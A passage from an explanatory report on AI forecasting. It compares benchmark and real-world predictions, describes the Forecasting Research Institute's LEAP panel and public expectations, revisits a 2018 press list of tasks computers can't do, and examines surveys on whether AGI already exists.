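Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the results give no sign that skill at predicting benchmarks carried over.

These figures all describe the group as a whole. Neither Epoch AI nor the AI Futures Project reports correlating each person's accuracy on the two kinds of question, which would show whether the same individuals were good at both. The AI Futures Project says its own staff did particularly well on both Cybench and public concern, but that covers only three people.

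People can also agree about scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. An important difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards it. Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later, including some who expected it much later. So the AI Futures Project is right to be cautious when it suggests that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on course for it in 2030.

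Some sociologists of benchmarking think that steady gains encourage people to expect more of the same. Forecasters' written explanations give this some support. Many extended earlier trends when they predicted revenue, and Epoch AI thinks the error on Cybench was large partly because people had not extended the trend there. But forecasters extended trends in revenue as well as in test scores, so benchmarks are not the only cause of the habit.

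### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has surveyed a panel called LEAP every month since June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

The typical expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. Experts also expected self-driving cars to provide 20 per cent of rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent. They expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent if the existing trend continued. None of these forecasts can be scored before 2030.

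In mathematics the panel already looks too cautious. Only 23 per cent of the experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In September 2026, the benchmark's makers declared its hardest tier saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it. The institute has said that recent results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the experts' forecasts about jobs and working hours also turn out too low, that would be better evidence of a link between the two kinds of forecast than anything in the 2025 survey.

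A list of achievements can complicate a forecast, as one of the panel's questions shows. The institute described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The institute first reported that experts gave this a 23 per cent chance. Readers pointed out that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent would choose "rapid" and most of the others would choose "moderate" would answer 23 per cent, while thinking that "rapid" had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute corrected its wording.

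A critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI. Panelists who expect less than that must still choose it, so the results may overstate the panel's confidence in progress. This is plausible, but nobody could confirm it without asking the question again with a less ambitious option.

### What the public believes

Researchers could test directly whether news of a passed test changes people's minds about AI by showing some people a report that a machine had passed a famous test, showing others an unrelated report, and then asking both groups about AI. It is unclear whether anyone has published such an experiment, so the evidence is indirect.

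News coverage has exaggerated some results. Canaan and colleagues describe an article that called AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, "smart and self-aware" and said it had created another AI as smart as itself. After Deep Blue's victory, writers in the New York Times imagined future machines with ambitions outside chess, such as becoming famous. Other coverage was more careful, and Canaan and colleagues warn that their examples are not representative. The articles also show only what journalists wrote, and readers may not have believed them.

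AI Impacts reports that its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Many people therefore came across its list or its headline dates, but the ranking does not show whether any of them changed their minds.

The poll about the country's most important problem suggests that news of milestones has had little effect on the public's priorities. In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test and two companies announced gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, but the share of Americans who named computers or technology rose only from about 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent. The question is a crude measure of expectations, because a person may think that AGI is near and still worry more about prices or immigration.

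The LEAP panel found that the public predicted less AI progress than experts did in 71 per cent of comparisons, and more in 21 per cent. For example, the public gave a 43 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040, while experts gave 63 per cent. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier studies, though the institute adjusted the results to represent the country. Publicity about passed tests may have raised the public's expectations, but they are still generally lower than the experts' expectations.

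### A press list eight years later

The Digital Trends article is typical of the lists that reach general readers. Its author called predictions of what computers can't do "a fool's errand", but made six such predictions and hoped to be wrong.

| Item | What the article asked for | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing funny jokes | Write and perform an original three-minute set that makes half of an audience of non-programmers laugh | Untested as worded |
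| Writing good novels | A novel that resonates with readers, whether popular or literary | Not met |
| Formulating creative strategies | Argue as originally as a great lawyer, or lead a company in a bold new direction | Unclear |
| Being human | Show compassion, and fill roles such as telling patients they are dying or coaching a top team | No agreed test |
| Making a cup of coffee | Enter a random American home, find everything and brew the coffee | Not met |
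| Beating human sports teams | For example, win at football with a team of robots | Not met, as far as is known |

When the joke-writing program of 2018 had to say what you get if you cross a cow with a rhino, it answered "a bungee with a dog". Language models can now at least write jokes that make sense, but the test also requires a performance and a laughing audience. The AI systems that ran small shops have not shown the judgement of a top executive. Passing a Turing test does not settle the item about being human, because that part of the article was about compassion. Whether a patient wants to hear bad news from a machine also depends on the patient as well as the machine.

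Machines have not clearly passed any of the six tests in eight years, so the author's predictions have lasted better than the introduction suggested they would. This may be partly because the predictions are vague, since nobody can announce that a machine has succeeded at "being human". The list also omits mathematics and programming, where machines improved most. The article's worst mistake was to claim that machines had arguably already passed Nilsson's employment test, which is not one of the six.

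The article documents one kind of influence, that of older lists on newer ones. It credits Wozniak with the coffee test and has the robot push "the correct buttons" in a random American home, much like the wording then circulating online.

### Researchers who say AGI already exists

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AGI existed. Of these, 22.3 per cent said that it did, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. Just over half thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

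Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This is a much lower standard than high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, so a researcher could say without contradiction that AGI has arrived and that high-level machine intelligence is many years away. The definition also doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so some of the disagreement may be about what "AGI" means.

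The sample is small. If Cybernews had chosen the 103 people at random, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.223 × 0.777 / 103) ≈ 0.08,

or about eight percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 30 per cent. Nothing in the report suggests that the choice was random. The participants had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that nobody had reviewed. About 44 per cent were from Europe, 26 per cent from Asia and 21 per cent from North America. Playtech itself warns that the results do not represent a consensus among scientists.

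The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a larger survey that found more doubt. It covered 475 people and was part of a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Rossi, who had helped organise the replacement for the Turing test ten years earlier, led the project. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they cannot show how many researchers changed their minds.

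Cybernews asked its questions about a month after OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3. Some respondents may well have had that score in mind, but they may also have been thinking of the mathematical results or their own experience with the models. To separate these influences, Cybernews would have had to ask the same people before the announcement, or at least ask them for their reasons.
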